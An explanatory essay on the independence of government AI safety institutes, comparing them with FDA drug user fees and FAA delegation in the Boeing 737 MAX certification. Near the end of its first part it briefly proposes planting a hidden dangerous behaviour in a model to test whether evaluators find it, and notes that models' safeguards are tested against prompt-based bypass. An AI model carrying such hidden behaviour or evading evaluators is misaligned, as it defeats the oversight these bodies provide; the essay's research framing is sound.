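# How funding and staffing affect the independence of AI safety institutes

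## What AI safety institutes do and what independence means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain that now have similar bodies. The names vary and keep changing. The British AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

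AI safety institutes are one kind of evaluator, meaning any public or private body that tests AI models or AI companies' safety practices from outside the company. Most of what evaluators care about comes from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator needs money, access to the models and people who understand them, and the companies it judges have plenty of all three. Independence means being able to draw on those companies and still judge them on the evidence.

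### How an evaluation works

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluations as techniques that test AI systems across many tasks to learn how they behave and what they can do. A safety evaluation focuses on abilities relevant to a particular danger. In its early rounds, the British institute tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or carry out long sequences of actions that people would struggle to control. It also tested whether users could get past the model's safeguards through prompts.

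Testers start from a broad question of this kind and turn it into tasks they can score, such as breaking into a practice computer network with a planted flaw. They give the model instructions and software tools, run it many times, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. Someone then has to explain in writing what the scores mean for the original question.

Judgement enters at every one of these steps. A model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with a better one, so a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up too soon. Testers also choose the tasks and decide which results go in the summary. An evaluator that leans towards a developer therefore doesn't have to falsify anything. It can simply stop a little early. (Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, whom Araujo and colleagues cite, have a more basic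 complaint: companies can game the tests, and a model tested in isolation reveals little about its effects in use.)

Evaluations inform the institutes' other work, which Araujo and colleagues sort into research, standards and cooperation between governments, companies and scientists. The mix differs by country. Japan's institute, for instance, announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to build on other institutes' work.

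### Access without powers

The British, American and Japanese institutes all started without regulatory powers. They could neither demand a model from a company nor stop its release. The European AI Office is the main exception, since it also enforces the European Union's AI law.

Governments had reasons for not giving these institutes hard powers. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presents testing as preparation for regulation, with understanding the capabilities and risks of advanced systems as "the first step". Araujo and colleagues add that bodies without hard powers stay small and quick, and avoid the political fights over such a valuable industry. British law also has limited reach, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

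Institutes therefore make requests, and companies mostly agree to them. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes' government status helped in those negotiations, since a company that refused might bring on stricter rules. The American arrangement is openly cooperative. NIST houses the American center, and its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government and says that the center will work through voluntary agreements.

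The British institute's access to new models depends heavily on goodwill, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The reason quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "because they're American companies". The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain had no legal means of objecting to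 either Anthropic's decision or the White House's request.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a voluntary system cannot ensure that testers see a model before it comes out, that companies report incidents, or that anyone acts when the government and a developer disagree about how safe a model is. The committee listed the lack of powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment among ten gaps in the British system.

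Such powers seem to involve a trade-off for an institute's independence. There is less reason to influence an institute that cannot block a release, but it also has no recourse when a company refuses to cooperate. Araujo and colleagues lean towards keeping regulation in other hands, partly because an institute that cannot punish companies finds it easier to work with them, though they grant that rules might be technically sounder if one agency had both the expertise and the authority.

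### Independence from whom, and in whose eyes

Most writing on the independence of safety institutes focuses on pressure from industry. But an institute belongs to a government, and the government of the day has its own interests. It may want good news about a national champion or bad news about a foreign one. The 17-day interruption doesn't fit neatly as pressure from either industry or the institute's own government, since a foreign government acted on the British institute through the companies.

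The American center raises concerns about independence from the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In November an Associated Press story, which PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), described a request that officials at the center report informally to a White House office.

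An institute's independence from government has to allow for some government direction. Ministers answer to voters for how much risk the country accepts, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that this decision belongs to a government accountable to Parliament. The useful distinction is probably between the institute's findings and the government's decisions. A government may properly tell an institute which risks to study, and may release or restrict a model against its advice. It compromises the institute's independence when it changes the findings or keeps unwelcome ones from the people who need them.

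Accountants also distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance, a distinction that applies well to AI safety institutes. An evaluator is independent in fact if its ties do not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider would conclude that they do not. An evaluator can have either kind without the other. A scrupulous tester who owns shares in the company being tested is independent in fact but not in appearance, while a body with faultless written rules may still employ people who soften their findings.

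The appearance of independence matters because outsiders can inspect ties and procedures but not states of mind, and because a finding that nobody trusts changes little. Publication provides much of what outsiders can inspect. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The American center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still issues guidance, including a draft on evaluation practices on which NIST is taking comments until February 2027. None of this shows that any test result was wrong, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

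### What counts as regulatory capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier social science to define regulatory capture by two conditions: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry caused it by influencing policymakers through an identifiable mechanism. This academic definition is narrower than the common use of "capture" for any closeness between a regulator and an industry. It excludes cases where a company lobbies for a good rule and gets it, and cases where officials write a bad rule without industry influence, even if companies profit.

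The older theory of regulatory capture, which dates to the economist George Stigler in 1971, concerned established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. The modern definition also includes rules that are too weak, patchy enforcement, and underfunded agencies.

Wei and colleagues listed 15 mechanisms of industry influence and asked experts which mattered in US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops such models. Agenda-setting, in which industry shapes what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control over information in nine. Donations and gifts came up in only four. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was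 already captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had.

The interviews show what informed people noticed early in 2024. They cannot measure how much any mechanism influenced a decision, and they mostly concern policymaking rather than model testing. The first half of the study's definition is also hard to apply. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees named 14 different goals. If people disagree that much about the public interest, they will also disagree about whether an outcome harms it.

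For evaluators, bias is a more useful concept than capture. Bias here means a shift in judgement towards somebody's interests for reasons other than the evidence. An evaluator can be biased without being captured, for example if it is lenient with a model that turns out to be harmless.

### Four routes to bias

The most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence is reliance on a payer. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees or free computing power risks losing them whenever it reports a harsh finding. If this risk affects its judgement, we would expect it to treat the payer more leniently than the payer's rivals. We would also expect this leniency to increase with the payer's share of the evaluator's budget and decrease when someone else chooses the evaluator. A company legally required to pay a fee to a body it cannot replace has much less influence over that body than a client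 who can switch evaluators the next year. A public institute faces the same pressure from the ministers who propose its budget, but over findings that embarrass ministers.

Individual staff who expect to move to a developer may not want to offend it. If so, we would expect them to be lenient towards likely employers, especially in the months before they leave. The effect should be weaker where a cooling-off period (a time during which certain jobs are barred) applies. But ambition might instead make staff stricter, because companies want capable people and finding a serious flaw shows capability. Wei and colleagues found their experts divided on how much the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry, mattered in AI at the time. One expert compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and expected a lot of movement, because so few credible experts both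 had no industry ties and would not want an industry job later.

The third route is dependence on the company for information and access, which may not involve money. An evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. This should affect what it chooses to test and publish, and when, more than the scores, and the effect should be weaker where the law guarantees access. Even an evaluator that isn't afraid of losing access can reach wrong conclusions if the company withholds something important. Those errors should occur where the company's disclosure was incomplete, and rules about fees or future jobs wouldn't prevent them.

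The last influence on independence is shared background and outlook, which the literature calls cultural capture. Wei and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar James Kwak, describe three versions of it: officials more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they know socially, and people of higher status. Institutes are exposed to this because they recruit from a small field. Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, early senior hires at the American and British institutes, had both worked at OpenAI. A shared outlook is likely to make officials lenient towards the industry's general practices rather than towards one firm, and much of that leniency is likely to consist of not thinking to ask certain questions. It would probably persist even if every financial tie were removed.

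But a researcher's background does not reliably predict their opinions. One interviewee recalled asking a group of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

### Why bias is hard to prove

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator paid by developers finds no serious problem in 18 of the 20 models it tests, while a publicly funded one finds none in 12 of its 20. The fees may have made the first evaluator more lenient. Or perhaps careful developers are the ones who hire outside testers, in which case their models are safer and the favorable verdicts are correct.

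Developers may also have picked an evaluator whose methods were already generous, and everyone involved can be sincere. An interviewee of Wei and colleagues described industry as supporting people whose convictions "happen to line up with theirs", rather than paying anyone to change their mind. People who think a company is reckless are also less likely to apply there, and so less likely to join an institute after working there. Money and jobs will then go together with friendly opinions without having caused them. The public may still get a skewed picture, since the generous evaluator does more of the testing, but a conflict-of-interest rule aimed at changing individual judgement would not correct it.

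Often nobody knows whether an evaluator judged a model correctly. If a model goes on sale and no disaster follows, the evaluator that cleared it may have been right or lucky. When the harms in question are rare and severe, even a long period without one is weak evidence that the evaluator was right. There is also little data for statistical analysis, because a few developers release a few important models each year.

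A convincing study needs a way around these obstacles. It helps to compare an official's verdicts on companies that might hire her with her verdicts on companies that never would, or an evaluator's record before and after its funding changed. This gives a baseline, although the companies may still differ in ways nobody recorded. An outside measure of the truth, such as a repeat test by people with no stake in the result, separates lenient verdicts from correct ones. Random assignment deals with selection because a lottery, rather than the company, decides who tests whom, as economists arranged for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But random assignment alone shows only that a tie to the company changes verdicts, and researchers still need some measure of the truth to work out which verdicts are wrong.

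The effect of funding on evaluators is easier to test in AI than in most kinds of inspection, because researchers can deliberately train a dangerous ability or hidden behavior into a model, give copies to evaluators with different funders, and compare how many in each group find it. However, a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that ordinary training produced by accident.

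## The FDA and fees paid by drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the companies now pay for most of the review work through user fees. A user fee is a charge, set by law or contract, that a company pays to help fund the body that reviews it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced these fees in 1992. They covered 7% of the cost of the drug review program in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and 77% in fiscal 2025, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

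When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the danger often shows up in patients within a few years, and the agency adds a warning or the drug leaves the market. These events are an imperfect measure of whether the approval was right, but they give researchers evidence from outside the review, which is an advantage over studying AI evaluators.

### What companies pay and what they get

Drug companies pay an application fee when they submit a new drug and an annual fee for each approved product. In fiscal 2025 an application with clinical data cost $4.3 million and the annual fee was just over $400,000, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. The application fee was $100,000 in 1993, according to Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*

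The fee system keeps a company's payments largely separate from the FDA's decisions about its drugs. A company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the FDA later decides. The agency pools the money rather than treating it as payment for a particular review. It sets fees to meet a revenue target that the law fixes by formula, with 80% due from annual fees and 20% from applications, so approving one more drug mostly spreads the same target over more products. A company that dislikes the FDA's standards also can't choose a different regulator for the American market.

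Many applicants pay nothing. The law exempts most drugs for rare diseases, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The agency counts in "full application equivalents" because some applications require only half the fee. By that measure, companies paid fees on 68 applications in fiscal 2025 and paid none on about 51.

In return for the fees, the FDA promises the industry that it will meet goals for how quickly it reviews drugs. The agency had no binding time limits on new drug reviews in the two decades before the Act. From 1997 the main goals were six months for priority drugs, which treat serious unmet needs, and ten months for most others. The agency promised to meet the ten-month goal for 90% of applications. Congress at first restricted the money to the review itself. Later versions of the law let the FDA spend it on advice during a drug's early development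 and on safety monitoring after approval, so the fees now also pay for some of the work of finding the agency's mistakes.

### The funding floor

Congress meant the fees to add to its own funding, and wrote conditions into the law to stop them from replacing it. The FDA may collect and spend fees each year only if three conditions are met. Congress must give the agency as a whole at least as much as in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation, and must name the fee amount in that year's spending law. The FDA must also spend at least as much of its ordinary appropriations (the money Congress votes to it) on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. People in the field call the spending conditions "triggers".

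The third condition matters most for the balance between public and private money, but it is weak. The FDA calculated the minimum for fiscal 2025 as $288 million, and it spent $399 million of public money alongside $1.36 billion in fees. Congress could therefore have cut public funding by more than a quarter without breaking the rule, which would have raised the fee share to about 83%. The minimum rises only with inflation, while the fees have also grown with the workload and with each new list of promises, so the public share fell from 93% to 23% even though the law was designed to protect public funding.

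Requiring a minimum level of spending on one activity can also take money from others. When the House of Representatives proposed its FDA budget for fiscal 2026, agency sources told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the FDA might have to cut other work to keep its drug review spending above the minimum (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*).

### Renewal and the bargaining that comes with it

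Congress authorizes the fees for five years at a time. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the agency's goals, and the FDA sends it to Congress. Patient groups, consumer groups and academics can comment. But the Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2024, Congress had generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged in every renewal. The FDA depends so heavily on the money that people often describe the renewal as "must pass" legislation.

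The FDA's current authority to collect these fees expires on September 30, 2027. Preparations for the next version, which would run from fiscal 2028 to 2032, began with a public meeting in July 2025, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. Industry and the agency then held 127 negotiating sessions, as Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026*. The FDA consulted patient and consumer groups separately. At the seventh of these consultations, a half-hour online meeting in May 2026, FDA staff confirmed that the talks with industry were over, according to minutes from the FDA (2026).

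The FDA published the draft letter in August and took comments until mid-October. It must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). A senior FDA official said in November that the midterm elections would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to operate on its reserves, which covered about eleven and a half weeks of operating costs at the end of fiscal 2025.

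Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the new deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring than the one before it. Its contents still give a fair idea of what paying companies ask for. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), companies would get new kinds of meetings with the agency before they apply and after it inspects their factories. The FDA could extend a deadline once, by three months, to let a company fix problems found in an inspection. An outside contractor would also study the agency's first-round reviews to help reduce missed deadlines and avoidable "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve an application as it stands.

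That last item reflects a reasonable industry complaint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that the agency sends too many such letters for drugs it could ultimately approve, often over manufacturing problems, and that patients wait longer as a result. But a study designed to find refusals that came too easily won't detect lax approvals. BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association, describes itself as a lead industry negotiator of the agreement. The industry as a whole therefore helps decide what counts as good performance by its regulator, although no single company can buy a decision through this process.

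The government of the day can also use the fees to pursue industrial policy, which has little to do with how well the FDA reviews drugs. Alongside the letter, the FDA has proposed legislation that would halve the application fee if a company ran at least one early trial in the United States, and would limit the small-business waiver to American companies.

### Faster reviews

Reviews became much faster after 1992, but the cause is disputed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says reviews took more than 29 months on average when the Act passed, and the median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the change somewhat, because a few very slow reviews pull the average up. Olson says review speed increased by 50% in the first decade, and asks how changing who paid could have caused that.

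Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Because this period includes about fifteen years without fees, the researchers could examine how review times changed with both the number of FDA staff and the introduction of industry fees. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more for review times than its source.

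If that is right, Congress could have achieved most of the speedup with public money. The estimate can't be extended very far, since by the same arithmetic another 1,000 staff would save 33 months, which is longer than the average review took in 1992. The study also measures only review time, and an agency with enough staff to work quickly could still approve drugs too readily. The result therefore suggests that reviews became faster mostly because the FDA had more staff, not because the money came from industry, but it leaves open whether industry money changed the agency's standards.

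### Deadlines and unsafe drugs

The best-known evidence of harm from the deadlines is a study that Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. It compared drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline with drugs approved at other times. They reasoned that officials under pressure to decide would sometimes approve a drug before settling their doubts about it. In their first figures, 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

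The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections and published new figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the revised rates were 15% for the 88 approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. Carpenter admitted his team had missed "four or five" boxed warnings, and said the FDA's own records had omitted many more.

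The gap remained after the correction, but it depends on so few drugs that disputes over a handful of labels could change the result. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of those 13 turned out to have no serious problem, the rate near the deadline would fall to about 10%.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again over a longer period and with more kinds of safety problem. They found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suggested that an agency will tend to put meeting deadlines ahead of avoiding bad decisions, because a missed deadline is visible at once and may lead to a funding cut, while a bad decision comes to light slowly, if at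 all. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the last stage of a review, when officials work out the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks, suffered most.

Some of this may reflect differences between the drugs rather than rushed reviews. Reviewers probably spend longest on the drugs with the most doubtful evidence, so those drugs would reach the deadline undecided even if nobody rushed, and would later have more safety problems because they were riskier to begin with. The simple comparison in the 2008 figures can't rule this out, because the group of "others" mixes quick, easy approvals with late ones. The 2012 study matched similar drugs to deal with the problem, but matching accounts only for recorded differences.

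In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and additional variables, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, so both sides were already involved in the dispute. The lack of a statistically significant link doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because such rare events provide only weak evidence for or against an effect.

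The reply's summary disputes the safety result but does not mention the bunching. The deadlines probably affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. It is plausible, but unsettled, that they also made some of those decisions worse.

### Weighing speed against safety

Delay can also harm patients, who may get sicker or die while a good drug waits for approval. The working paper *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* points out that regulators and critics had argued about this for decades with very little measurement. In the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008, Tomas Philipson and co-authors tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of faster approval. They estimated that faster access under the first two versions of the Act saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies submitted in the same period and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the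 loss of at most 56,000.

On those numbers, the benefits exceeded the harms even in the worst case. But the benefits and harms were estimated from different kinds of evidence. Philipson and co-authors estimated the economic value to companies and consumers of having drugs on sale sooner, then converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients whom early access had saved. If people pay a lot for a drug that does little for them, this method overstates its health benefits. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that were withdrawn, so it omits harm from those that stayed on sale with new warnings. However, its upper limit attributes all the harm from the withdrawn drugs to the Act, although the FDA would surely have approved some of them anyway.

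The life-year estimate and the deadline studies can both be right. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may bring a net benefit if they save enough time, even though they link the safety problems in their data to tens of thousands of additional hospitalizations, adverse reactions and deaths. If a program is worth having but causes avoidable harm at one point in its timetable, the sensible response is to change the timetable. The life-year estimate is also weak evidence of independence, because a biased regulator could save many life-years by approving useful drugs quickly.

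### Money, deadlines and staff

The 1992 Act introduced industry money, deadlines and additional reviewers together, so a comparison of drugs approved before and after it measures the combined effect of all three, along with everything else that changed in medicine in the 1990s. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen, a long-standing critic of the fees, thought that drug approval had suffered, but he attributed this to the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with the Act and its renewals, as well as to the money itself (Wolfe, 2014).

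The deadline studies do better because they can compare drugs reviewed within the fee period. Industry money helped pay for the reviews of both a drug approved a week before its deadline and one approved three months earlier, so the existence of the fees can't explain a difference between them. Staff size can't easily explain it either, unless staffing happened to be worse near deadlines. The 2003 study of approval times can partly separate the effect of staff numbers from that of the funding source, because staffing also varied before the fees began.

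None of this work isolates whether FDA reviewers became more lenient because companies were paying. The fee exemptions allow one comparison. If payment directly softened judgement, the agency should be easier on applicants who pay than on similar applicants who don't. But the two groups are seldom similar. Drugs for rare diseases often rest on small trials, and the FDA has good medical reasons to accept less evidence when patients have no alternative. A large difference is also unlikely because the fees are pooled, so the agency loses nothing by being harsh to one payer.

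Even so, the source of the money matters, because the industry demanded the deadlines in exchange for paying. If the deadlines do cause unsafe approvals, industry funding contributed to those approvals even if no reviewer felt grateful to a company. A search for biased individuals would miss this influence, because it would come from the terms of the agreement. Congress could keep the fees but remove the terms from the negotiations, for example by setting the review goals itself after consulting companies and patients equally.

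### Where reviewers go next

Besides paying fees to the FDA, drug companies hire some of its former reviewers. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two cancer doctors, traced the careers of 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases at the agency between 2001 and 2010. They reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 26 had left the agency and that 15 of these later worked or consulted for drug companies.

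The reviewers who went to work for drug companies made up 58% of those who left, or 27% of all the reviewers. Headlines tend to use the larger figure. Neither figure shows how the reviewers behaved while they were at the FDA, or whether companies prefer lenient reviewers or demanding ones. Drug companies are the largest of the few employers for specialists in judging cancer drugs, so we would expect many departing reviewers to go there even if all of them had been strict.

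Economists have studied other agencies by comparing how officials treated their future employers with how they treated other companies. This comparison would be hard to do well at the FDA, because specialists in medicine, chemistry, statistics and pharmacology all assess the same application, and each reviewer handles few drugs. That makes it difficult to attribute a decision to one person's hopes of a job.

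Losing staff can weaken a regulator, wherever those staff go next. According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass exodus the year before. Money was probably not the main obstacle to hiring in drug review. The FDA finished fiscal 2025 with $335 million in fees it could spend later, and its main drug center had filled only one of the four new reviewer posts that the year's fees were meant to support. User fees can protect a regulator's budget from a hostile or indifferent government, but they don't guarantee that people will want to work there.

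### Aduhelm and close contact

Regulators can also become close to a company through ordinary work. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined why the FDA approved large companies' drugs sooner, using 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. The paper tested capture as one explanation, but concluded that large companies had an advantage mainly because the agency knew them better from their earlier submissions and because it favored the first drugs to enter a disease area. The effect of familiarity grew when two companies merged.

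Familiarity may be harmless. A reviewer who has read ten applications from a company knows how it runs its trials and how far to trust its data, and can reasonably work faster on the eleventh. But she may also give the company the benefit of the doubt when she shouldn't. Approval times alone don't show whether faster reviews come from knowledge or leniency, so it would help to know whether drugs from familiar companies have more safety problems later.

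The approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, is the most troubling recent example of such closeness. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It then reanalyzed the data and argued that one trial had succeeded at a high dose. FDA officials worked through the results with the company over the following year. In November 2020 the agency asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved Aduhelm in June 2021 through an accelerated procedure, because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain and officials thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned in protest.

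After an investigation, the staff of two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the twelve months from July 2019. They could not establish the true total because the agency had not kept records of all of them. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers. The briefing package included a separate review by an FDA statistician, Tristan Massie, who argued in the review and at the meeting that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. An internal FDA review found that the collaboration had exceeded the norm in some respects. The agency maintained that it had based its decision on the science and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job.

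Biogen was subject to the same fee rules as its competitors, so the fees don't explain why it got such unusual attention. Its close contact with officials is a better candidate for explaining the approval, since officials who spend a year helping to build an argument may find it hard to judge that argument impartially. But other pressures also favored approval. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, advocacy groups badly wanted one, and some senior officials sincerely found the successful trial convincing. Congress also chose to examine this case because it had gone wrong. Estimating the general effect of close contact would require studying equally close collaborations that ended in a refusal or in a drug that worked.

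Fees and contact with companies are partly linked, because the user fee agreements specify which meetings a company may request and how quickly the FDA must respond. The draft for 2028 adds several more meetings. Much of this contact is useful, since a company can learn that its trial design is inadequate and fix it before patients enroll, and the agency hears about problems that a written application might obscure.

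The congressional investigators recommended that the FDA keep a record of every substantive contact with companies and set rules for when it may write a joint briefing document. They did not ask it to stop talking to companies. An agency funded entirely by public money would need the same rules.

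## The FAA and checks done by manufacturers' own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new aircraft designs are safe enough to fly in the United States. It gets most of its money from general government revenue and taxes on airline tickets, aviation fuel and air cargo, not from fees that aircraft makers pay for reviews. But many of the people who check new Boeing aircraft against the FAA's rules are Boeing employees. The FAA is therefore a test of what happens when a regulator depends on industry for staff rather than money.

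Under an arrangement called delegation, a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. It became controversial after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's conclusion that the FAA had suffered regulatory capture is open to dispute, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length, and other investigations support much of its account of the certification.

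### How delegation works

The law lets the FAA authorize qualified people outside the agency to do certification work for it. For large manufacturers, it does this through the Organization Designation Authorization system, which it introduced in 2005 and had fully in place by 2009. The FAA authorizes the company, and the company appoints a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members.

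For a new design, Boeing writes plans for showing that the aircraft meets each rule, and the FAA decides which items to check itself and which to leave to the delegates. Boeing's engineers then run the tests and analyses. For each delegated item, a delegate examines the evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. The FAA is supposed to review the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskiest items, before it issues a "type certificate" approving the design. Each finished plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let Boeing issue.

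The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood items and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A routine check and a review of the flight controls count equally in that figure, so the FAA could in principle delegate that share of tasks and still keep the most important decisions.

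The FAA delegates some checks to manufacturers' staff because it has too few staff to check everything and because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than outsiders do. It has done this for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same.

Boeing pays its delegates, supervises them and decides on their careers, and they have no outside employer. Inspectors stationed at banks and nuclear plants also work close to the companies they check, but their regulator employs them. Evaluators who work inside AI companies likewise keep an outside employer.

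Delegates had a closer tie to the FAA under the older system, in which the agency appointed them individually and they dealt regularly with a contact there. Under the newer system, Boeing chooses them, and its managers and advisers stand between them and the FAA's experts, partly because the agency wanted fewer inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared. The FAA can still remove a delegate who performs badly, but it rarely does, and one removal took more than three years.

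### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. The same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

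People at Boeing had noticed the main weaknesses years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015 a delegate asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. In 2016 a delegate questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed that concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made small adjustments.

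The House investigators found no evidence that any delegate had told the FAA about the simulator result or these concerns. At least four delegates knew about the simulator result, but no rule specifically required them to report it.

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system that adjusts the plane's tail. A delegate approved the plan. Boeing later replied that its staff had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the software's existence but objected to how the company had presented it.

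### How the FAA lost track of the software

At first the FAA kept most of the certification work on the MAX, delegating 28 of 87 tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). These included reviewing safety documents about MCAS, which the FAA had originally planned to do itself.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign of the MCAS software that gave it more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. Neither did the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, because Boeing had not updated the relevant plans. FAA test pilots in another office knew about it because the change affected their flight tests, but they didn't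 tell their colleagues. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual.

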